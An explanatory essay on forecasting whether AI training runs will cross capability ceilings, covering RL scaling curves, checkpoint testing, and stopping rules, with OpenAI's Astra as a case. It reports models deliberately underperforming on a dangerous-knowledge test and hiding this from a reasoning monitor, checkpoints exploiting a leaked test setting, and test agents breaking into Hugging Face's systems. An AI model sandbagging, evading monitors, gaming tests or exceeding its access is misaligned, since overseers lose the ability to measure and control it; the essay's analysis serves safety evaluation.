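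METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before, so a doubling is not an extreme assumption. If AI systems take over more of the research, as Pachocki expects, forecasters may face such changes more often and have fewer data points from each new period.

Zhang and colleagues have a reasonable way to tell when a forecast is out of date. If too many new models score above the curve, somebody has probably found a better method, and the curve should be refitted. This works well for keeping a leaderboard forecast current, but it comes too late for a capability ceiling, because it relies on the scores of the same models that the forecast should have flagged before training.

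## What post-training adds to the forecast

If thezvi reads OpenAI's chart correctly, the pretraining loss of the company's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 was far more capable. GPT-4 failed a third of HumanEval's short programming problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved every problem on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and correctly answered 92.4% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Someone forecasting from pretraining loss alone would have expected GPT-5.2 to perform about as well as GPT-4.

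GPT-4.5 had a larger base model than GPT-4, but many people found it disappointing when it came out in February 2025. thezvi estimates that its loss was close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by Transformer, partly because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

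This is strong evidence that predicting the loss is not enough to predict what the finished model can do, but weaker evidence about how much post-training added. OpenAI may have changed tokenizers in between, which could hide some progress in pretraining, and better training data may have improved abilities that don't show up in the loss on code. GPT-5.2 can also reason at length before it answers, so some of its lead comes from computation during the test.

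The base model may still have mattered during the flat stretch. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes that the company built reasoning models because GPT-4 was already good at reasoning in written steps. The same reinforcement learning might have improved GPT-3.5 much less.

How much post-training adds also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues compared base models with the best post-trained models at the same pretraining compute. The base models scored nearly as well on the knowledge-heavy MMLU-Pro but far worse on hard mathematics and instruction following. A forecast from pretraining may therefore be adequate for a ceiling on knowledge of dangerous chemicals but badly wrong for a ceiling on multi-step hacking.

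### A curve for reinforcement learning

A forecaster could still allow for post-training if its effect were predictable. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to do for reinforcement learning what earlier researchers had done for pretraining. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves as training goes on:

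R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the success rate after an amount C of reinforcement-learning compute, and R0 is the starting rate. A is the final level, which the curve approaches but never reaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose two training recipes start from the same base model, which solves 20% of the problems. The steady recipe has a final level of 60% and reaches half its gain after 5,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour is one GPU-hour). The fast recipe has a final level of only 50% but reaches half its gain after 1,250. With B at 1 for both, the formula gives:

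| GPU-hours | Steady recipe | Fast recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 28% | 35% |
| 5,000 | 40% | 44% |
| 20,000 | 52% | 48% |
| 45,000 | 56% | 49% |

A developer who compared the recipes after 5,000 hours would prefer the fast one, but the steady one is ahead in any run longer than 10,000 hours. Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals in practice, which is a good reason to fit a curve instead of comparing early scores.

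Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They set aside 1,000 of the training problems and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. They left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because including them made the curve less stable.

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used the same number, on an older type of chip, for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, which took 3.75% as much compute as the model's pretraining. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their run, and the later results followed it closely. On a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 hours and predicted the results up to 45,000. When they repeated a shorter run three times, the fitted final level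 varied by about 2 points either way.

Khatri and colleagues describe these as predictions from the initial stages of training, but the main one needed half the run. It is still valuable for a developer to learn halfway through that a model is on course to cross a ceiling. But this is not a prediction made before training, because by then the base model exists and has been through 50,000 hours of reinforcement learning.

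Forecasting the result before pretraining requires knowing how the final level depends on the base model. Khatri and colleagues found that the larger Scout model had a much higher final level than the 8-billion-parameter model, and passed the smaller model's final level with only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Two models are too few to establish a scaling law, which Khatri and colleagues leave to future work.

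### Beyond the training problems

Khatri and colleagues tested their curve mainly on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. A ceiling is more likely to concern something the developer did not deliberately train for. Scores on the 2024 AIME did rise along with the held-out scores, and a run that combined mathematics with programming followed the curve in both subjects. But when the researchers updated the model on small batches of problems, its scores on outside tests stalled early while the held-out score kept improving.

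In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 programming ones. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350 to test the predictions, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute. The predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all tests, but much less reliable for programming and planning.

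They also compared the S-curve with a simpler rule used in several other 2026 studies, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 steps, the two were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the other model levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

Suppose a model gains 3 points with each doubling of compute, and the ceiling is 15 points above its current score. If that rate holds, the model will reach the ceiling with 32 times the compute. If the curve levels off 10 points above the current score, no amount of compute will get it there. A forecaster with only the early results could not tell which to expect.

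The direction of the effect can also be uncertain. Cheng and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 3 the same mathematics training as Qwen3, and both models got better at mathematics. On many tests in other subjects, one model improved and the other got worse. So a developer can't assume that training on harmless problems will leave a dangerous ability unchanged, or that an effect seen in one model family will appear in another.

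Letting the base model try each problem many times might show how much post-training could add. A base model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. If reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing approaches more often, the share of problems the base model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts should be an upper limit on its score after training.

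The results give this idea partial support. Cheng and colleagues found that training usually raised the score on a single attempt but lowered the score over 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics, as if the model had narrowed its range of solutions. On a puzzle called BoxNet, however, training on mathematics raised Qwen3's single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and its score over 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%, so the limit doesn't hold strictly. Even where it holds, it is loose. A forecaster using it on BoxNet could have predicted only that the single-attempt score would end up below 34%.

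### Fine-tuning small models as an early signal

A developer can also make forecasts by post-training the small models it already has. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* describes a way to do this for tasks on which every small model scores at chance. Fine-tuning on examples of a task makes scores start to rise at a higher pretraining loss, meaning in weaker models. With more examples, the rise starts in even weaker models.

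Suppose that after fine-tuning on 6,400 examples, scores start to rise once the pretraining loss falls to 2.4. With 1,600 examples they start at 2.3, and with 400 at 2.2. Each fourfold cut in the examples has lowered the starting point by 0.1. Three more such cuts leave about six examples, roughly what a tester would put in an ordinary prompt, so the forecaster predicts that scores will start to rise without fine-tuning at a loss of 1.9. No model with a loss near 1.9 has to exist yet. (The real curve need not be a straight line, but the reasoning is the same.)

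The researchers tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, nearly all of which scored at or near chance when prompted without fine-tuning, and checked the predictions against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They then left out the most advanced checkpoints to see how early the method would still work.

| Test | How much more compute the first model above chance had used |
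|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

The researchers counted a prediction as a success if it came within 0.1 of the true loss, which is fairly lenient. In the earlier example, with a threshold of 2.2 and a floor of 1.8, an error that large would change the estimated model size by a factor of 2 or more. With the full set of checkpoints, the predictions for all four tests were well within that limit. The researchers note that a fourfold range is far smaller than the thousandfold range in OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores, although OpenAI used problems that its small models could sometimes solve.

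"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" also tested a harder task, the APPS programming problems, of which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16%. Fine-tuning again shifted the point at which models start to solve the problems. The paper predicted that a Llama 2 model would reach that point without fine-tuning at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction, because Meta never trained a Llama 2 model of that size.

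The method predicts when a base model will start to beat chance with a few examples in the prompt, but not how high the score will go or what extended reinforcement learning would add. For predicting a capability ceiling, this limitation matters more than the method's range. The researchers also doubt that fine-tuning on one task will work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

The fine-tuned scores may be more useful than the prediction made from them. If a small model scores at chance when prompted but well above chance after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, its prompted score was a poor guide to what a developer could get out of it. Developers can learn this with little compute before the large run starts, using the kind of training that the finished model will go through anyway.

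### Forecasting through a fixed recipe

All of this suggests giving the small models the same post-training as the large one and extrapolating from the results. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing that in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. To forecast scores on tests where small models get almost nothing right, they put part of a worked solution in the prompt as a hint. They showed either its opening or the whole text with some words hidden, and varied how much the model could see.

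Scores rose smoothly as the hints grew, and a bigger hint had much the same effect as a bigger model. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters needs 60% of the solution as a hint to score 30%, one with 4 billion needs 40%, and one with 16 billion needs 20%. The pattern implies that a model with 64 billion parameters will score 30% with no hint.

Four of the five model families in the study had already been through post-training. Three were from Alibaba's Qwen series and the fourth was Google's Gemma 3. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted their formula to the smallest models in each family and predicted the scores of the largest on the AIME or on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. The fifth family consisted of base models tested on GSM8K. Across all five, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for an ordinary scaling law. For the base models,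 a variant that uses a stronger model to supply the hints came within 3 points of the true score over a thousandfold increase in compute.

These results suggest that post-training need not ruin a forecast as long as every model in the comparison gets the same treatment. The study does not show how to predict what a new method, or more reinforcement learning, would add to a given model. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only as a possible later use. The hints also require a worked solution to every problem, which is easy to get for school mathematics but much harder for an attack that nobody has carried out yet.

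### One base model on both sides of a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues show that even a small change in post-training can matter. During reinforcement learning, some chips generate the model's answers and others use those answers to adjust the parameters. The two groups run slightly different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and training is very sensitive to this mismatch. Khatri and colleagues reduced it by computing the model's last layer with more digits. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the fitted final level from 52% to 61%.

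Suppose a regulator had set a ceiling of 56% on that test. Given enough compute, one version would end up below the ceiling and the other above it. Both versions have the same base model, pretraining loss and practice problems, so no forecast from pretraining could have separated them. A forecaster also can't simply add 9 points for extra precision, because removing the precision fix from Khatri and colleagues' final recipe, which combines several improvements, made little difference to the same model.

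The amount of training matters as much as the method. The steady recipe in the table passes 50% only after 15,000 GPU-hours, so a ceiling at 50% would allow a run of 10,000 GPU-hours but not one of 20,000.

A developer who wants a forecast before pretraining therefore has to plan the post-training first. The plan would have to specify the method, the practice problems, the length of the model's answers, the amount of compute, and how long the model may reason when testers measure it. The developer can then put small models through the same steps. If any part of the plan later changes, the forecast no longer applies. For instance, OpenAI hopes to give the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra further reinforcement learning, which would require a new forecast even though the pretraining is finished.

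Developers will find this commitment hard to accept, since months can pass between planning a run and post-training the result, and by then they will usually know better methods. They could instead commit to a maximum amount of reinforcement learning and make a second forecast before exceeding it. Neither commitment binds someone who steals the parameters or downloads them after the developer releases them. If others may obtain the model, the forecaster would have to assume the best post-training that anyone is likely to give it.

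## Whether evaluations during a run can catch what the forecast missed

A developer that keeps changing its post-training plans will struggle to keep any forecast valid. It could rely less on forecasts and more on measurement. If testers examine the model often enough during training, they should see a dangerous ability begin to develop in time for the developer to stop. Nobody would need to know in advance at what loss or scale the ability appears.

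The first draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, took roughly this approach. In that draft, published in December 2023, OpenAI planned to test its models before, during and after training, often enough to notice any meaningful change in their capabilities. During training, testers can measure the real model instead of extrapolating from much smaller ones. But the ceiling applies to the finished model, so they still need a forecast, though it only has to cover the rest of the run.

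### Testing a half-trained model

A thorough checkpoint evaluation has five steps:

1. Engineers save a checkpoint while the main run continues. The copy needs protection from thieves, and OpenAI encrypts the checkpoints of its most capable models.
2. They train the copy a little further while lowering the learning rate, to bring its loss down to about what it would be if the run ended there.
3. They give it brief post-training so that it follows instructions, uses tools and does not refuse the test questions.
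4. Testers run automated tests and call in experts if the results are worrying.
5. A forecaster compares the results with what the forecast predicted for that point in the run.

For the fourth step, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives". Scalable evaluations are automated, and OpenAI decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. Deep dives include attacks by human experts and laboratory studies. A group of company leaders reviews the results and either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for deeper testing.

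As an example of the fifth step, suppose a forecaster expected a model to score 30 halfway through the run and 45 at the end, with a ceiling of 50. The halfway checkpoint scores 36. If the model stays 6 points ahead of the forecast, it will finish at 51, just over the ceiling. The best forecasts made during a run have typically missed by about 2 points on familiar tests, so a 6-point gap is a good reason to revise the forecast.

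### Why a checkpoint looks weaker than the finished model

A developer can save time by skipping the second step, but the checkpoint will then look worse than it should, because a high learning rate leaves some error that disappears when the rate is lowered. This effect contributed to Kaplan and colleagues' mistake about model size.

Even a small effect on the loss would matter. If a model of Chinchilla's size has a loss 0.03 too high because its learning rate has not yet come down, it will look, under the corrected Chinchilla formula, like a model trained with little more than a third of the compute. A developer could measure the effect on its small models by testing each one before and after lowering the learning rate, but a correction based on those measurements may not carry over to a large model, just as Meta's gains from practice problems did not.

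Testing a checkpoint after only brief post-training can understate its capability by much more. In the earlier example of the steady reinforcement-learning recipe, a checkpoint given only 1,250 GPU-hours would score half of what the model reaches after 45,000. Better tools alone can make a similar difference, as they did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified.

Safety training lowers scores too, because the model refuses some of the questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both the ordinary score for the company's September 2026 model and a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

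| Biology test | Threshold, based on experts' scores | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the test of tacit knowledge, Astra scores 17 points below the threshold or 10 points above it, depending on how one treats refusals. The higher figure is an upper bound, because Astra would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong.

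Testers can instead use a version of the model trained not to refuse. Post-training this separate version changes more than its willingness to answer, and it does not always score higher. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, OpenAI's non-refusing version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. On a test of predicting which animal cells a coronavirus can enter, the non-refusing version scored 0.45 and the ordinary version scored 0.42.

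### Underperforming on purpose

A model might also score badly on purpose. OpenAI told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. If the ceiling had been 75%, this drop would have hidden that the models were well above it.

When OpenAI told the models to avoid detection, a monitor that read their written reasoning caught nearly all the questions that Sol got wrong on purpose, but fewer than 11% of those that Astra got wrong on purpose. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly tried to do this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the findings on evading monitors come largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade them. They are evidence that Astra can hide its ability, but only weak evidence that it would do so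 unprompted.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that monitoring is getting harder partly because models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. In its tests without written reasoning, Sol had a 50% success rate on mathematics problems that would take a person 3.6 minutes, while Astra had the same rate on problems that would take 30.9 minutes. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

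An early checkpoint is probably too weak to deceive its testers in this way. This is only partly reassuring, because the checkpoints that matter most are the more capable ones closest to the ceiling.

### When a checkpoint looks too strong

Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. In one OpenAI test, the model had to identify which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some intermediate checkpoints inferred that there was only one from a setting name in the test software that contained "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test.

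Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it had memorized from its training data. OpenAI suspects that such memorization inflated the score.

These errors would cause false alarms, while the others would cause missed crossings. A developer can't assume that they cancel out, because a leak in one test doesn't correct for short post-training in another.

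### Behaviour too rare for a small test

Testers may try a checkpoint on a thousand prompts, while users might send the released model billions. This makes it hard to check a ceiling on something the model rarely does. Even if the behavior never appears in n test prompts, its true rate could still be about 3/n.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) found a way to predict rare behaviour from a small sample. For each prompt, they estimate the probability that the model will give a forbidden response, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. If the forbidden response is a specific text, they can calculate its probability from the model's probabilities for each token, without waiting for the model to produce it.

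Most prompts have a negligible probability of producing the behaviour, so Jones and colleagues concentrate on the riskiest few. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. As the number of prompts grows, the highest probability among them rises, and its negative logarithm falls roughly as a power of the number of prompts. OpenAI used a similar curve to forecast GPT-4's coding scores, but with compute in place of the number of prompts.

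Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one in 100 million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in a million chance. The negative base-10 logarithm of that chance has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it falls by a quarter with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest of a million prompts will have a chance of about 0.3%. Anyone who sent that prompt a few hundred times would probably see the behaviour.

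The forecasts stayed accurate for up to a thousand times as many prompts as Jones and colleagues had tested, on behaviours that included giving chemical instructions and trying to gain power. That range is impressive, but it would still limit a forecaster with a thousand test prompts to predicting behaviour over a million prompts.

These forecasts are for a model that does not change, so they can show what a checkpoint would do if many more people used it, but not what it would do after another month of training. They also assume that later prompts will resemble the test prompts, which is doubtful if some users are looking for ways around the safeguards.

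### How much of a run follows the last test

Developers have usually scheduled their tests by compute. If they test each time compute doubles, and the run ends just before the next test, half of the run comes after the last test. If they test at every fourfold increase, three quarters of the run can come after the last test. In a 100-day run at a steady pace, the last test would fall on day 50 under the first schedule and day 25 under the second.

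Those are the worst cases. If the run is equally likely to end anywhere between two tests on a logarithmic scale, on average 28% of the run comes after the last test when tests are spaced at doublings, and 46% when they are spaced at fourfold steps.

A score can rise a lot between the last test and the end of training. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the corrected formula implies that the second half of the data lowers the loss by about 0.02, and the last three quarters by about 0.05. In an earlier example, a score climbs from 10% to 60% while the loss falls by 0.04. Roughly half of that climb could come after the last test if the model is tested each time the data doubles, and all of it could if the model is tested each time the data quadruples.

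Spacing tests by compute works even less well for reinforcement learning. That stage can add only a few percent to the compute used in pretraining, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, so a developer that tested at every doubling could finish it without testing the model. Spacing tests by effective compute would help in principle, because a method that adds a lot of ability counts as a lot of compute, but the developer has to test the model to find out how much ability the method added.

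Testing more often narrows the gap, but it can require much more training. If each test requires extra training equal to 2% of the planned run, five tests increase the amount of training by 10%, and 25 increase it by 50%. Testing also takes time. OpenAI's experts had up to 64 copies of Astra work together to break into a widely used web browser. The copies took 29 hours to break into a version that lacked some protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. If the main run continues during tests like these, the results apply to an earlier version of the model.

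A sensible compromise is to test often where the forecast predicts a steep climb in capability and less often elsewhere. But if the forecast is wrong about when the climb will happen, it may happen while tests are infrequent.

### What developers promised, and what they require now

In its 2023 draft, OpenAI promised tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from the same year, Anthropic promised tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, including in the middle of a run, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 so that either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in post-training and similar methods would trigger a full assessment.

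OpenAI has since tied its tests mainly to deployment. Its 2025 framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address. If the company's "forecasts and threat models" suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company will also choose "an appropriate checkpoint" to test during development. OpenAI therefore needs a forecast to decide whether to test a checkpoint, even though testing during development was supposed to make forecasts less important.

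OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, requires tests before deployment but says only that risk assessment "may take place" during development. The framework does include a useful safety margin, because OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

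OpenAI's more recent statements give more attention to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. Depending on their needs, assessors can get checkpoints, source code and training data. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs, and METR will carry out two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

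Outside access would make it harder for a developer to skip a test or ignore the result. However, METR's assessments concern alignment and monitoring, and don't measure whether the model is approaching a capability ceiling.

### How OpenAI discovered Astra's level

Astra is the best public example of a model that reached a developer's highest danger level during development. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

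On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to all use of the model with tools.

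OpenAI was already slowing down for another reason. In July, agents in one of its hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cited both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was still holding back its largest planned run while it studied the models' behaviour in smaller runs.

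The large run restarted on 28 August, once OpenAI had put new safety and security requirements in place. Four days later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first of its models to reach that level. The larger runs it had held back were for future versions of Astra, so delaying them did not stop Astra from reaching Critical. OpenAI already had a model that might be Critical while it was deciding whether to train its models further.

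The evidence for the designation was strong, but some results counted against it. In OpenAI's assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

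People who favour frequent testing can reasonably count this as a success, because OpenAI noticed the ability before releasing the model and strengthened its safeguards. That may be enough under a rule that requires safeguards at a certain level, but it would have been a missed crossing under a ceiling that no model may cross.

### Whether OpenAI saw it coming

In its three posts about these events, OpenAI attributes the finding to tests of the model and expert judgement, and does not mention a forecast made before training. It may have had an internal forecast that it did not publish, but other evidence suggests that it was at least partly unprepared for the timing.

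In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after it could no longer rule out that level, it still described those changes as future work. It also added the stricter controls on Astra in response to the test results. If OpenAI had made a confident forecast, it would probably have had those controls ready before the model was finished.

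OpenAI could not have forecast Astra's score on one of the tests it used. It worried that Astra had seen the flaws in ExploitBench during training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. A forecast would have required running small models on those flaws before training began, which nobody could have done. OpenAI could have registered a forecast for another test, but many of the older ones had become too easy. The Critical level is also defined in words, so a forecaster would first have had to decide which scores counted as reaching it.

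The closest thing to an advance warning came in late 2025 and concerned High, the level below Critical. GPT-5 had scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August, and a later model scored 76% within a few months. Axios reported that OpenAI said it expected the trend to continue and was planning as though each new model could reach High. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High. The warning was sound and early enough to be useful. But OpenAI was preparing for any new model to reach High, which is easier than predicting which planned run will do so.

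Even a careful forecaster might have struggled to predict Astra's capabilities. The model came from OpenAI's largest training run up to then, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). For the first time, other models played a significant part in supervising the training, so small models trained by the older method might have been a poor guide. Sol's results also gave mixed signals. On a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Sol solved 68.7% of the tasks within four attempts and Astra solved 99.2%. On a test of breaking out of restricted software environments, Sol succeeded on only 1 of 22 targets and Astra on 10.

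## What an early stopping rule would require

OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra only after test results suggested that the model might have reached the highest danger level. With a stopping rule, a developer decides, before it has a promising model to lose, when it will refuse to start a training run, halt it, or hold it for review.

A usable rule has seven parts.

| Part | Example for hacking ability |
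|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Share of a fixed set of hacking tasks that the model completes after agreed post-training |
| Ceiling | 50% |
| Forecast with an error range | Success reaches 50% at 10^26.5 FLOP, give or take half an order of magnitude |
| Tolerated probability of crossing | 5% |
| Test dates | Ten dates, fixed before the run |
| Action | Halt the run, lock up the checkpoint and test it again |
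| Enforcer | An outside agency that can block the run |

### From a forecast to the largest permitted run

Suppose the forecaster in this invented example fits a logistic curve, a common type of S-curve, to the success rates of smaller models:

success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, so it rises by 1 with every tenfold increase. The midpoint, m, is the value of x at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets the steepness. The forecaster estimates m at 26.5 with a standard error of 0.5, and assumes the errors follow a bell curve. The developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP.

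If k is 2, the curve predicts a success rate of 27%, which is well below the ceiling, but the model could still cross it. The ceiling is at the midpoint of the curve, so the model will cross it if the true midpoint is below 26. That is one standard error below the estimate, which has a probability of 16% under a normal distribution.

To reduce the probability to 5%, the developer must stay 1.645 standard errors below the estimated midpoint. This gives 26.5 − 1.645 × 0.5 = 25.68, or about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For 1%, the distance is 2.326 standard errors, and the largest permitted run is about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a run of that size would be permitted at 5% but not at 1%.

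A limit of 5% matches the earlier judgement that a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a limit of 1% would imply it is 99 times as bad. Approving the original run at 16% makes sense only for someone who thinks a missed crossing is less than about five times as bad.

The steepness of the curve, k, does not affect these limits because the ceiling is exactly 50%. With a ceiling of 20%, it would affect them substantially. If k is 2, the curve passes 20% at about 10^25.8 FLOP, and the largest run with a 5% chance of crossing falls to about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The forecaster would also have to allow for error in k.

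### How the safety margin grows with forecast error

The safety margin here is the factor by which the permitted run falls short of the estimated midpoint, 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Standard error, in orders of magnitude | Largest run at 5% | Margin | Largest run at 1% | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 1.5 times | 1.9 × 10^26 | 1.7 times |
| 0.25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.6 times | 8.3 × 10^25 | 3.8 times |
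| 0.5 | 4.8 × 10^25 | 6.6 times | 2.2 × 10^25 | 15 times |
| 1 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 44 times | 1.5 × 10^24 | 210 times |

Doubling the standard error squares the margin. A developer with a poor forecast therefore gives up far more compute than one with a decent one, and has a strong reason to improve the forecast. To get the 10^26 run approved at 5%, the developer in the example would have to reduce the standard error from 0.5 to 0.3.

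A developer could also simply claim a standard error of 0.3. Somebody else should therefore calculate the error, preferably from forecasts that the developer registered before earlier runs. Few developers will have many such forecasts. If the figure of 0.5 comes from only five, it is uncertain, and the usual statistical correction lowers the limits to about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 5% and 6.6 × 10^24 at 1%.

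When every small model scores at chance, a realistic error range might span several orders of magnitude, so the rule would block almost any large run.

### If the curve has a break

The standard error covers uncertainty about where the midpoint lies if the old curve still holds, but not the chance that the curve changes.

A run's chance of crossing the ceiling can change if, for example, the developer adopts a better training method after making the forecast. If the method makes compute four times as effective, the midpoint, where a run has a 50% chance of crossing, moves from 10^26.5 to about 10^25.9 FLOP. A run that had a 5% chance of crossing now has a 33% chance, and one that had a 1% chance now has 13%. A rule can deal with this by cancelling the run's approval whenever the training method changes.

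An ability that arrives suddenly is harder to allow for, because nobody knows at what scale the jump will come. Suppose the largest model tested so far used 10^25 FLOP, and the forecaster thinks each tenfold increase in compute has a 10% chance of producing a jump that takes the model over the ceiling. The chance that the 10^26 FLOP run crosses the ceiling then rises from 16% to 24%. The largest run that keeps the chance of crossing to 5% falls from 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP to about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

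The 10% figure is a guess, and it can't be derived from a scaling law. But even a rough guess makes the rule account for a possible jump, so it depends on the distance from the last tested model as well as the distance to the estimated midpoint. This is a good argument for scaling up in small steps and testing after each.

### Ten tests instead of one

Each test during a training run adds to the chance of a false alarm. If a test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time and the developer runs ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

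Medical researchers have the same problem in clinical trials, where they want to look at the results early so that they can stop if a drug clearly works or clearly harms patients. But every look gives a useless drug another chance to seem effective by luck. They therefore set a false-alarm rate for the whole trial, usually 5%, and divide it among the looks. The table gives the rate that three standard methods allow at each of ten evenly spaced looks.

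| Method | First look | Fifth look | Tenth look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split (Bonferroni) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Pocock | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | Almost zero | 0.3% | 3.7% |

The Pocock method can set a looser threshold at each look than an equal split would, because the looks overlap. The tenth look includes all the patients from the previous nine, so a lucky streak tends to affect several looks at once. Without any correction, ten looks at the same trial have about a 19% chance of a false alarm, rather than the 40% they would have if the looks were independent. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires very strong evidence early, when few patients have finished treatment, and leaves most of the permitted false-alarm risk for the end. A later refinement by the statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets lets researchers change the timing or number of looks, provided every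 look counts toward the same total risk. A developer who sees an odd result and wants an extra test would need a similar method.

Checkpoint scores are correlated too, but for other reasons. Testers usually give every checkpoint the same questions, so a leaked answer may inflate all ten scores. The chance of at least one false alarm could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, depending on how much of their error the tests share. A developer could estimate this chance by running the full test schedule on many small training runs known to be safe and counting how many trigger an alarm.

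In a drug trial, analysts usually assume the drug's effect stays the same, and later analyses measure it more precisely. A model changes during training, so testers can't simply pool its scores from day 40 and day 80, and an alarm that is false on day 40 may be true by day 80.

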